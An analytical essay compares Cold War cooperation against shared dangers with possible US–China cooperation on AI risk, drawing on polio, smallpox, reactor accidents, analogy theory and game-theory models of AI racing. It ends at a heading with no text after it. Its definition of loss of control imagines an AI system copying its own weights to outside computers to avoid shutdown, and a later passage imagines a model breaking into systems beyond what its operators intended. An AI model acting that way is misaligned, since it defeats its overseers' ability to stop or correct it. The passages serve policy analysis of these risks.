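# Cold War cooperation on shared dangers and US–China cooperation on AI risk: where the comparison holds and where it fails

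## Which dangers did the Cold War blocs tackle together?

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, each with its allies, from the late 1940s to 1991. Throughout, the two sides prepared for nuclear war with each other, but they occasionally worked together against dangers that neither could keep out of its own territory, such as epidemic disease, air pollution and reactor fallout. Shared-danger cooperation is joint action by rival states against a harm that threatens both, while the rivalry continues. Many writers and officials now cite the Cold War record as a reason to think that the United States and China could cooperate on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Whether it is a good reason depends partly on what the Cold War partners did together, what each gained and what each had to give up.

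### Polio

In the mid-1950s polio, a virus that paralyses some of the children it infects, was spreading in the Soviet Union, and American researchers were ahead in fighting it. Early in 1956 the Soviet government sent a medical mission to the United States under the virologist Mikhail Chumakov. The mission visited Albert Sabin at the University of Cincinnati, who was developing an oral vaccine from live but weakened virus, and in June Sabin spent a month touring the Soviet Union in return. Sabin had reason to look abroad because he could not properly test his vaccine at home, where millions of children had already received Jonas Salk's earlier vaccine, made from killed virus.

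The trials started small, according to *Sabin Saves the Day* (Vargha, 2018). Sabin sent virus strains to Anatoli Smorodintsev in Leningrad, who vaccinated 67 children in 1957 and worked up to 20,000 in 1958. Chumakov, in Moscow, asked for as much vaccine as Sabin could spare and got enough for 300,000 children. By the end of 1959, the two Soviet teams had vaccinated more than 15 million people. On 16 December, the health minister ordered that everyone between two months and twenty years old, about 77 million people, be vaccinated by the following July.

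The Soviet Union got a vaccine it had not had to invent, and Sabin got the largest polio field trial in history. Both sides took risks for the exchange. The US Department of Defense warned that the materials and research could help someone make biological weapons, but the State Department and the FBI let the exchange go ahead. In Moscow, a visiting Hungarian paediatrician met virologists who thought the vaccine must be dangerous because the Americans were not trying it on their own people. Some of them suspected a plot to kill Soviet children. According to *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy* (Hotez, 2017), Chumakov had to bypass an obstructive health minister and go to the Kremlin before the large trials could start.

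American scientists doubted the Soviet figures. In 1959, at an American suggestion, the World Health Organization (WHO) sent Dorothy Horstmann, a polio specialist from Yale, to spend seven weeks inspecting the trials in the Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia. She judged the vaccine safe and the Soviet tracking of polio cases sound. Hotez writes that her visit also confirmed that the vaccine worked, but according to Vargha, Horstmann found the effect hard to measure because many of the children had already had Salk's vaccine and little time had passed. American regulators did not license Sabin's vaccine until 1962. By then Hungary, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union had been using it on a mass scale for about two years, and their officials were presenting the results as proof that socialism looked after children better.

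### The Moscow agreements of 1972

In May 1972 President Richard Nixon travelled to Moscow for a summit that people remember mainly for arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union also signed four science agreements there, covering the environment, health, space, and science and technology in general.

The environmental agreement, whose text appears in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *U.S. and U.S.S.R. Sign Environmental Cooperation Treaty* (1972), named eleven areas of work, from air and water pollution to earthquake prediction. It created a joint committee that would meet once a year, alternating between Washington and Moscow. The two countries agreed to exchange scientists and data, hold conferences and run joint projects, but the agreement did not require either to reduce any emissions.

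The health agreement began with cancer, heart disease and the effects of the environment on health. The two countries had already exchanged 38 American and 32 Soviet medical delegations since 1958, along with 194 individual scientists. Roger Egeberg, who had negotiated the agreement for Washington, gave Congress these numbers in hearings published as *U.S.-U.S.S.R. Cooperative Agreements* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1972). He added that the medical exchanges had continued when relations were bad and other exchanges suffered.

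In space, the shared danger was a crew stranded in orbit. If American and Soviet spacecraft could dock with each other, either country might rescue the other's crew, and neither would have to pay for a rescue craft on permanent standby. The two countries agreed to test this, and an Apollo and a Soyuz docked in July 1975. NASA's *50 Years Ago* credits the Soviet engineer Vladimir Syromyatnikov with the docking mechanism, and the International Space Station still uses a descendant of it. Neither country gave away much. Each built its own equipment to common specifications, and George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, assured the House that exchanging hardware or technology was "not an objective of the project". He also mentioned a benefit unrelated to rescue, which was that NASA would otherwise have had no crewed missions between 1973 and 1978.

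McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, conceded at the same hearings that a scientist might get more research done if left alone in the laboratory. He defended the agreements largely for the contact they created between two societies that knew little of each other. The White House took a similar view four years later. Scowcroft (1976) recommended renewal to President Gerald Ford in *Renewal of US-USSR Bilateral Technical Agreements on Health, Artificial Heart and the Environment*, citing concrete scientific progress, a growing network of contacts, and access to Soviet officials and regions that had been closed to Americans. That access was most of what Moscow gave up. Washington gave money, staff time and some openness, and worried about getting a fair return. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to cut projects that did not benefit both sides, although Ford's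 science adviser found the exchange reasonably balanced.

Agreements of this kind can easily stay in force while the two sides do little under them. A memorandum in the Reagan Library records that the environment and health agreements were still in force under President Ronald Reagan but running at a low level, partly because of the political atmosphere and partly because the United States had restricted high-level contacts with the Soviet Union.

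### Acid rain and reactor accidents

Acid rain forms when sulphur and nitrogen compounds from burning fuel mix with water in the air, often far from where they were emitted. In Scandinavia it was acidifying lakes and killing fish, and much of the pollution came from abroad. Showing which countries it came from required measurements on both sides of the Iron Curtain. A monitoring network called EMEP did this work. It took shape in 1977 under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, to which both blocs belonged. The historian Rachel Rothschild argues that the network furthered détente, the easing of relations in the 1970s, and that Norway then built up enough political capital to bring Western polluters into negotiations (her research is summarised in New York University's *Environmental cooperation in 1970s helped ease Cold War tensions*, 2016). The history chapter *Combatting “Acid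 Rain”* describes an unexpected alliance between the Nordic countries and the Soviet Union in the talks.

The result was the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution of 13 November 1979. UN Today counts 32 signatories, among them the Soviet Union, the United States and Canada. At first they gave up very little, agreeing only to acknowledge the harm, keep measuring it and try to lower emissions. Separate protocols later set numerical targets, such as the 30 per cent cut in sulphur called for in the protocol signed at Helsinki in July 1985. WRI's *The Most Successful Air Pollution Treaty You’ve Never Heard Of* credits the convention with preventing 600,000 premature deaths a year in Europe. However, that figure describes the treaty after forty years of growth, most of them after the Cold War had ended.

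The two nuclear conventions came much faster. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and Moscow made no public announcement until the 28th, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency met in special session and adopted one convention on early notification and another on assistance. The notification convention requires a state to report any accident that could send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. The assistance convention sets out how states ask for help and offer it. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), and did so on 27 October, one month after its adoption. It gave every member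 a right to be warned and a duty to warn others, but did not require any of them to close a reactor.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

The record also includes failures. In early April 1979, a cloud of anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), after maintenance work compromised its air filters. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) reports that at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, as *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) notes.

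American agencies did not believe the Soviet claim that tainted meat had caused the anthrax outbreak, but strong public evidence against it took fifteen years to appear. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most fell within a narrow zone that ran from a military facility to the southern edge of the city, in line with the wind just before the outbreak. Livestock had died farther out along the same line.

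The US–Soviet health agreement was in force that spring, and the Soviet Union signed the air pollution convention seven months later. Moscow had no general objection to sharing bad news about disease or air pollution. But the health agreement did not help in this case, because the disease was also a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, had banned the kind of work done at Compound 19, and an honest report would have exposed a secret weapons programme.

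### The cases side by side

The comparison should also include three other cases. A Soviet deputy health minister proposed the eradication of smallpox, and an American led the effort. The United States shared some knowledge with the Soviet Union about devices that guard nuclear weapons against accident and unauthorised use. In 1963, the two countries set up the hotline, a direct link between their capitals.

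| Danger | Who held the means to act | Was the danger separate from a valued technology? | How people observed the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio (Soviet trials, 1959) | An American university scientist with the virus strains; Soviet state institutes with laboratories and patients | Yes, though the Pentagon saw a possible military use for the research | Doctors counted paralysed children |
| Smallpox (eradicated by 1977) | Governments, working through the WHO | Yes | Doctors and health workers recognised the rash |
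| Pollution and chronic disease (1972 agreements) | Government agencies and research institutes | Disease, yes; pollution, only in part, since it came from industry | Medical records and field measurements |
| Crews stranded in orbit (1972 agreement) | NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences | No: the risk came with crewed spaceflight | Accidents in flight, such as Apollo 13 in 1970 |
| Acid rain (1979 convention) | Governments, which owned or regulated the power stations and factories | In part: nobody wanted the sulphur, but everybody wanted the electricity | Dead fish and forests; a shared monitoring network |
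| Reactor accidents (1986 conventions) | Governments | No: the radiation came from reactors that states meant to keep | Radiation detectors in several countries |
| Accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion (safety devices) | Governments and their weapons laboratories | No: the devices sit inside the weapons | Each side's own accidents, many of them secret |
| War by misunderstanding (1963 hotline) | The two leaders | No: the danger lay in the arsenals themselves | The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 |

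The vaccines, which popular accounts tend to start with, are the least typical cases in the table. In most of the others, the danger came with something both sides wanted to keep.

### What cooperation on AI risk would cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model by having a computer adjust a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, step by step until the model performs well on the data and tasks they have chosen. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who has a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's help or knowledge. Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. They cannot recall the copies afterwards, and other people can retrain the model, for instance to remove safeguards.

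Some risks come from people who misuse a model, for instance to break into a power company's network or to work on a pathogen. Loss of control is a different risk, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot reliably stop or correct them. An example would be a system that copied its own weights to outside computers to avoid a shutdown.

The least demanding way for two governments to cooperate on such risks is for one to warn the other about a serious incident, much as the 1986 convention requires for reactors. Shared safety research goes further, with scientists exchanging methods for making models behave as intended and for noticing when they do not. Common testing means that both countries check their models for dangerous abilities in the same way, or at least accept each other's results. Horstmann's tour of the Soviet polio trials is a loose precedent.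 Limits on use are promises to keep AI out of certain roles, such as the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Limits on development, by far the most demanding form, would bar each side from training or releasing models beyond some level of capability, either entirely or until they had passed agreed tests. Among the cases in the table, only the acid rain treaty came to include a numerical limit on what its members did at home, and that took six years.

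The question is whether the Cold War record gives good reason to expect that Washington and Beijing can cooperate on AI risk, and in which of these forms. Four differences could undermine the comparison. Private companies build frontier models and hold most of the model weights, whereas governments controlled nearly all the means of action in the Cold War cases. Research that makes a model safer can also make it more capable, so help with safety may strengthen a rival. Experts disagree about how serious the harms of AI are, and the worst have not happened, whereas the harm of polio was plain from the children it paralysed. And AI may contain no separate target, like a virus or a sulphur compound, that the two countries could fight together while each kept everything else.

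## What must match for a Cold War precedent to hold for AI?

Whether any of these four differences matters depends on the argument that people draw from the Cold War. A compact version comes from Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*. Castro is vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. He recalls that American and Soviet scientists worked together on nuclear security and reactor safety while their governments remained rivals. Accidents would have hurt everyone, so everyone had an interest in preventing them, and "the same logic applies to AI". Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

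1. During the Cold War, hostile states cooperated against some danger, X.
2. X had certain features, F1 to Fn.
3. Those features made the cooperation possible.
4. The risks of AI have the same features.
5. Therefore the United States and China can cooperate on the risks of AI, even though they are rivals.

Fallout from reactor accidents crosses borders, governments controlled the reactors, and a duty to warn other states did not require anyone to close a reactor. Anyone who cites the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents as a precedent for AI is claiming, usually without spelling it out, that features like these explain why states signed it and that AI has them too. Historians can check in the archives that states signed the convention and that reactor accidents had these features. It is much harder to establish that the features explain why states signed, or that AI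 shares them.

### Which differences do damage

Counting similarities and differences is a poor way to judge an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows why with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody should conclude that congruent line segments do too, because the shared logical rules have nothing to do with why swans flock.

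The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that, in an argument from analogy, the features two cases share must be causally connected, in the first case, to what one infers about the second. She added that the argument fails if the second case is known to lack something essential to the first. Her critics replied that what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. Paul Bartha allowed for this in his 2010 account. One first states how the shared features produced the result in the first case, then asks whether the same connection could hold in the second. For Bartha, a disanalogy, meaning a difference that weakens the inference, is critical only if it breaks that connection.

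Reactors are buildings and AI models are files, but that difference alone does not weaken the comparison. However, fallout makes a reactor accident hard to hide, as it did at Chernobyl, while an AI incident inside one company's data centre may leave no trace abroad. If states promised in 1986 to report nuclear accidents partly because they could not hope to hide them, this difference would be critical for a promise to report AI incidents. It would matter much less for an exchange of visiting scientists.

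Some differences between two cases can strengthen an argument from one to the other. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, and some have inferred that simple life might exist on Mars. Cold makes life harder, so the inference is stronger for the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than for Mars today, although today's Mars looks more like Antarctica. Hostility similarly hindered cooperation in the Cold War cases, so if Washington and Beijing are less hostile to each other than Washington and Moscow were, that difference strengthens the argument that they can cooperate on AI risk.

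### Learning from the failures

Looking only at successes cannot show which features caused them, because the failures may have had the same features. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) therefore examines 24 technologies that modern states have used to arm themselves, and includes talks that produced no agreement.

One of their comparisons is especially useful because both cases involve the same two governments. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles. Their negotiations over anti-satellite weapons, which began in 1978, failed, as did further attempts in 1981–82 and 1987–89, even though both recognised that an arms race in space could make war more likely. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to the technology. By the 1970s American analysts could tell a military missile from a civilian space rocket, but a spacecraft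 able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also wreck it. Inspections might have settled such doubts, but satellites by then served so many military and commercial purposes that inspecting them would have exposed too many secrets. A danger to both sides, the one feature Castro names, was not enough to produce an agreement.

Specialists can disagree about why an agreement succeeded even when the case is well documented. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit surveillance satellites, which had become good enough to make inspectors unnecessary. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the rockets, since military missiles had moved into silos while space rockets grew larger and kept to well-known launch sites. If satellites explain the agreement, better monitoring tools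 might be enough to make one possible for AI, but if the changes in rockets mattered more, military and civilian AI would have to become visibly different from each other.

### The cases nobody cites

Advocates of cooperation cite cases where cooperation happened, which creates a selection problem. All eight cases from polio to the hotline ended in joint action of some kind. If rivals had made ten serious attempts to cooperate and these eight had succeeded, a new attempt would have about an 80% chance of success. If they had made a hundred attempts and the same eight had succeeded, the chance would be about 8%, but the list of precedents would be identical. A full count would also have to include the talks that never began because officials thought them hopeless, and those are almost impossible to count.

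In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year for the whole world and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The count includes terms that victors imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. Coe and Vaynman note that even the superpowers, whose negotiations made arms control widely known, signed relatively few agreements. These numbers probably understate the chances of milder forms of cooperation, because a state gives up less when it shares accident warnings than when it scraps missiles. It is hard to know by how much, because a ministry that quietly declines an offer of joint research leaves far less of a record than a failed summit does.

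One remedy is to study failures on purpose. *U.S.–Soviet Security Cooperation*, a collection of 21 case studies edited by George and others, covers unsuccessful efforts and "missed opportunities" as well as achievements.

Decision-makers are selective too. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) draws on interviews and declassified documents to argue that American officials deciding whether to intervene in Vietnam reasoned with historical analogies, and did not just use them to justify choices already made. Officials who thought of Munich in 1938, when Britain and France gave way to Hitler, saw a need to intervene. Those who thought of the Korean War saw the same need, but also a need to avoid provoking China. Those who thought of Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954, saw a reason to stay out. In Khong's account, policymakers tend to choose an analogy for its surface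 resemblance and keep it despite contrary evidence. The Cold War offers at least as many analogies to choose from. Someone who starts from the polio vaccine will expect cooperation on AI, while someone who starts from Sverdlovsk or the anti-satellite talks will not.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The word "can" in the argument's last line can be read as making either of two claims. The weak conclusion is that hostility alone does not rule out cooperation. The strong conclusion is that cooperation on AI is likely, or would work if the two governments tried it.

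To support the weak conclusion, a precedent only has to disprove the rule that hostile states never cooperate against a shared danger. The polio trials are an exception to that rule, and one is enough, even though AI is unlike a virus and many other attempts failed. This matters because, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026), the prevailing assumption is that cooperation with Beijing on frontier AI risks is impossible. The polio trials are evidence against that assumption if it rests on the two countries' rivalry, but not if it rests on the belief that nobody could check whether China was keeping its word on AI.

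The strong conclusion needs premises 3 and 4 and some idea of how often such attempts succeed. One half of it can also be true without the other, as happened when activity under the 1972 environment and health agreements fell to a low level during the Reagan administration.

The difference between the two conclusions explains how sensible people can disagree about the same history. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they circle the sun and turn on an axis, and some have moons. Susan Stebbing later found this "not unplausible" because Reid claimed so little. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. Someone can likewise accept that the Cold War makes cooperation on AI worth attempting without expecting it to succeed.

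### Who needs which conclusion

Henry Kissinger, who had conducted détente with Moscow, was cautious about the comparison. Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, call the differences between AI and nuclear weapons "at least as significant as the similarities". They list three differences: private companies lead the development of AI, the technology is digital and hard to observe or count, and it advances too fast for the kind of negotiations that once took decades. They compare proposals to pause AI or put it under a global body with nuclear proposals that failed, such as Washington's 1946 offer to hand its atomic weapons to an international authority, which Moscow refused.

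Kissinger and Allison first wanted a private conversation between Presidents Biden and Xi, with a group of scientists from both countries to advise them. The weak conclusion is enough to support that. In the longer run, they also wanted an international agency for AI comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That proposal needs the strong conclusion, but they weaken their own case for it by writing that limits on nuclear weapons emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing.

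Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, are more confident. They cite the American scientists who shared information with the Soviet Union about preventing unauthorised nuclear use, and they call cooperation on AI both necessary and, with the right approach, feasible. This goes beyond the weak conclusion, because a plan can face no general objection and still be unworkable. They also say which feature has to match. Cold War scientists could share some safety knowledge and withhold the rest. Knight and Singer think the United States and China could do the same with AI by discussing how to run safety tests and build outside safeguards such as content filters, while keeping secret their specific methods of attack and anything that requires access to a model's inner workings. Their case depends on whether AI safety knowledge can be divided in this way.

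They also offer two precedents from outside the Cold War. Boeing and Airbus compete under common safety standards, but their home countries are allies, so the example doesn't show whether hostile states can cooperate. Gene editing is a closer precedent. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, Beijing brought its rules nearer to international standards, at least on paper. But it did so mainly by changing its own law, which is very different from joint safety work with a rival.

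Castro proposes shared incident reports, research on containing dangerous models, and joint red-team exercises, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. He says that none of this requires trust or political alignment. The weak conclusion is enough to show that rivals can do these things, but he also expects the work to improve coverage of the risks and reduce duplication, which requires the strong conclusion. His precedent is also shakier than it looks. Some reactor safety work began before 1991, but the best-known laboratory exchanges on securing nuclear material date from 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so they are weak evidence about what governments do in the middle of a rivalry.

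*Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, an essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, followed the first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. It disputes the "flattened narrative" that the superpowers settled into stable deterrence after the Cuban missile crisis. Drawing on the historian Hal Brands, it describes a balance that kept shifting, with real negotiation starting only once the Soviet Union was close to parity. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to forgo a race in missile defences, and Kosygin angrily replied that defence was moral. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

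ChinaTalk concludes that talking about transparency is "at least not unhelpful", and the weak conclusion is enough to support that. It also calls it "absurd" to think that either country would restrain its AI development before progress reaches an obvious plateau. This second claim is also an argument from precedent. It depends on premise 3 as much as the optimists' arguments do, because it assumes that the arms talks had to wait for nuclear technology to stabilize. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is some evidence against that assumption. The superpowers agreed to keep strategic weapons out of orbit when space technology was still young, although they restricted where they put weapons, not what they developed.

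Any precedent also has to make sense in Beijing. Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, recounts in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) that he reminded a Chinese counterpart there of the nuclear coordination that Washington and Moscow built up after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." But China Daily quotes another person on the Chinese side, a speaker named Teng, who used the same history to argue for limited cooperation on AI.

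### The features to check

The strong conclusion depends on how far AI shares the features that plausibly helped bring about cooperation in some Cold War case. No case needed all of them, and a warning system needs fewer than a limit on development does. Four are the opposites of the differences already named: government control of the means to act, safety knowledge that does not strengthen the rival, agreed evidence of harm, and a danger separate from anything the partners want to keep. The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons suggest that limits also need objects that an agreement can identify, count and check, such as missiles in silos. It also helped that scientists in the two countries knew one another, and that some, like Chumakov, had enough influence at home to get past reluctant officials.

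## Is AI risk a common enemy or something each side wants to keep?

When smallpox disappeared, neither superpower seemed to have lost anything. It appeared to be an external hazard, a danger that neither side values or wants to keep. Nuclear missiles were different because each government feared the other's and relied on its own. The two could reduce that danger together only through mutual restraint, in which each side gives up some use of a thing it values on condition that the other does too. Under such an agreement, a side can get ahead by cheating, keeping its own weapons while its rival gives up theirs. Partners against an external hazard have no such incentive to cheat, though they may quarrel over who pays.

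### The campaign against smallpox

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide at the WHO's annual assembly in Minneapolis. The Soviet Union had stopped the disease from spreading at home by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan. Zhdanov argued that a joint campaign would cost less than vaccinating whole populations indefinitely, and the Soviet Union offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year. According to Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative*, the United States had little enthusiasm for the idea because it was already backing a WHO campaign against malaria, in which the Soviet Union had no part. The assembly adopted the goal in 1959, but for several years the programme had five staff and at most $200,000 a year.

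The United States changed its position on smallpox eradication in 1965. The malaria campaign was failing, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT, and American epidemiologists now thought smallpox would be easier to eradicate. The Vietnam War was also hurting America's reputation in the developing world, and President Lyndon Johnson wanted a cheap and uncontroversial way to show interest in international cooperation. He promised American help to end smallpox by 1975. A year later, the World Health Assembly voted on whether to spend $2.4 million a year on an intensified ten-year campaign. Henderson and Klepac (2013) recall in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that the plan needed 58 votes and got 60.

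When the intensified campaign began in January 1967, 10–15 million people in 31 countries were still catching smallpox each year. Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, led the campaign. Manela writes that senior WHO officials had pressed for an American because they feared an embarrassing failure and wanted Washington to take responsibility. Moscow objected at first because the programme had been a Soviet idea. Then Dmitry Venediktov, the head of the Soviet delegation, told Henderson that the Soviets had checked him out, found him honest and would support him. Henderson took care to credit Moscow with starting the programme, and he resolved problems with poor batches of Soviet vaccine in private.

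The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion vaccine doses that the campaign used. The United States gave about 190 million doses, and its contributions in cash and kind were the largest of any country, at about $25 million. The WHO's official history, in the chapter *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, puts the Soviet contribution at only $8.8 million, which is misleadingly low because the accounts priced donated vaccine at an average of $17 per thousand doses when industrialised countries were spending $30–40 to make the same amount.

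The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia on 26 October 1977. Health workers then searched for at least two years before international commissions would certify that the virus was gone, and the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980. WHO's *Statue commemorates smallpox eradication* puts the total cost from 1967 at about $300 million, two thirds of it paid by the countries where the disease was endemic. It puts the savings at more than $1 billion a year. The Center for Global Development calculates that the United States saves its entire contribution every 26 days because it no longer has to vaccinate.

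Smallpox was an unusually convenient enemy. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, another chapter of the official history, the virus had no known animal host and no long-term carriers, the rash made cases easy to spot, and the vaccine survived tropical heat. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) adds that accounts centred on the Americans neglect the progress many countries had made before 1967. Even so, nine years passed between Zhdanov's proposal and a properly funded campaign, largely because each superpower preferred the disease programme it had sponsored. Manela thinks it helped that the WHO could take the credit, since neither government would have given the other credit.

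### The virus as a weapon

While the Soviet Union was supplying smallpox vaccine, its military was turning the virus into a weapon. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes smallpox as perhaps the most powerful of the early Soviet biological weapons. In the early 1970s, virus from an open-air test in the Aral Sea infected a scientist on a research ship, who took the disease home to Aralsk. Zilinskas dates the outbreak to 1972 and reports five deaths. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reports three deaths, and its collection *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (2002) dates the outbreak to 1971.

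Soviet leaders started a second, larger secret biological weapons programme, which used genetic engineering, around 1972, the year Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior official who defected in 1992, told the CIA that the Soviet Union had stockpiled several tons of smallpox virus, according to Tucker's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate*. Henderson says in *From Russia without love* that Soviet scientists also worked out how to deliver the virus by missile.

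Eradication made this weapon more dangerous, because most countries stopped vaccinating the public once the disease was gone and each new generation grew up without immunity. Both governments wanted to end the disease, but one of them also wanted the virus for its warheads. Its weapons programme did not stop the eradication campaign. Rivals can evidently eliminate the part of a danger that neither wants while one of them secretly builds up the part it does want.

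### What each side gains by racing

An example makes the difference between the two kinds of danger more precise. Suppose two countries each choose between racing to build more powerful AI and holding back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one races, it gains A = 10 and its rival loses 10. If both race, these gains and losses cancel out. Racing also brings a risk of catastrophe, in which each country would lose L = 100. The probability of catastrophe is p1 if one country races and p2 if both do. The table shows one country's expected payoffs.

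| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −A − p1·L |
| **Race** | A − p1·L | −p2·L |

If p1 is 5% and p2 is 8%, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. When the rival holds back, racing yields 10 − 5 = 5 and holding back yields 0. When the rival races, racing yields −8 and holding back yields −10 − 5 = −15. Racing is better either way, so both countries race and get −8 each, although both would have got 0 if they had held back.

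If the risks rise to p1 = 15% and p2 = 20%, racing alone yields 10 − 15 = −5, so a country whose rival holds back should hold back too. But if the rival races, holding back yields −25 and racing yields −20, so the country should race too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, but both countries prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

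Two conditions produce the assurance game:

- Restraint is the best reply to restraint when 0 > A − p1·L, which means **p1·L > A**. The danger a country creates by racing alone must outweigh the prize.
- Racing is the best reply to racing when −p2·L > −A − p1·L, which means **(p2 − p1)·L < A**. The danger a country adds by joining a race must be smaller than the cost of being left behind.

With A = 10 and L = 100, p1 must be above 10%, and p2 must be less than ten percentage points higher than p1. If joining the race added more danger than that, say with p1 = 15% and p2 = 30%, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

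In an assurance game, a country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With risks of 15% and 20%, holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than 50% likely to hold back too. With risks of 12% and 15%, the rival must be more than 78% likely to do so. Inspections could give each country that confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, confidence alone would not help, because a country would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. It would need another reason to hold back, such as the prospect that the rival would start racing as soon as it noticed the country doing so.

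In the hazard game, by contrast, each country does better by helping. Suppose fighting a disease takes 2 points from a country but spares each of the two countries 5 points of harm. A country that helps is then 3 points better off, whatever the other does. It may still wish the other would do all the work, but it has no reason to sabotage that work. Smallpox fits this only roughly, because one neglected country could have reinfected the rest.

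In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race in which two firms can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only "pacing" is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The players in the model are profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China.

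Writers on the AI race disagree about which game-theory model fits the two countries. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is so dangerous that it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and then disputes that view. Much of the disagreement is about how likely the dangers are, and experts' estimates differ widely.

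### Three kinds of AI risk

Some AI risks come close to the hazard game, especially misuse by third parties. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) gives the example of a rogue actor who uses a model specialised in biochemistry to invent a pathogen, then makes and releases it. Neither government wants this, and a warning that stops one such attack could protect both countries. But the attacker has to get a model from someone. If protection means keeping the weights of the most capable models private, developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, would have to give up releases they value. Governments may also tolerate hackers who mostly attack the other side. In these cases, preventing even third-party misuse calls for mutual restraint.

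Accidents and loss of control are harder to classify. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) recall that in 1985 Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether their countries could put aside their differences if aliens invaded, and Gorbachev agreed that they could. Goldstein and Salib find the present situation remarkably similar. The comparison seems too optimistic, because American and Chinese companies are building AI on purpose and expect to profit from it, whereas aliens would arrive uninvited. A warning about a runaway system, or a better way of detecting one, could help both sides, as a vaccine does. But if safety requires slower development, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, depending on the size of the risk.

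Deliberate use of AI by states is the risk least like smallpox, because the capability that threatens one country is an advantage to the other. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats a limit on autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gains an edge by accelerating while the other complies. It also classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Some military uses may also be stag hunts. If each government fears that AI in its own nuclear command could start a war by mistake, it gives up little by keeping AI out.

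A single model can pose all of these risks. One that is good at finding software flaws could help a criminal, break into systems its operators never meant it to enter, or serve an army. Brundage and Werner therefore reject a simple rule that countries should compete on capabilities and share everything related to safety.

### Restraint in the missile age

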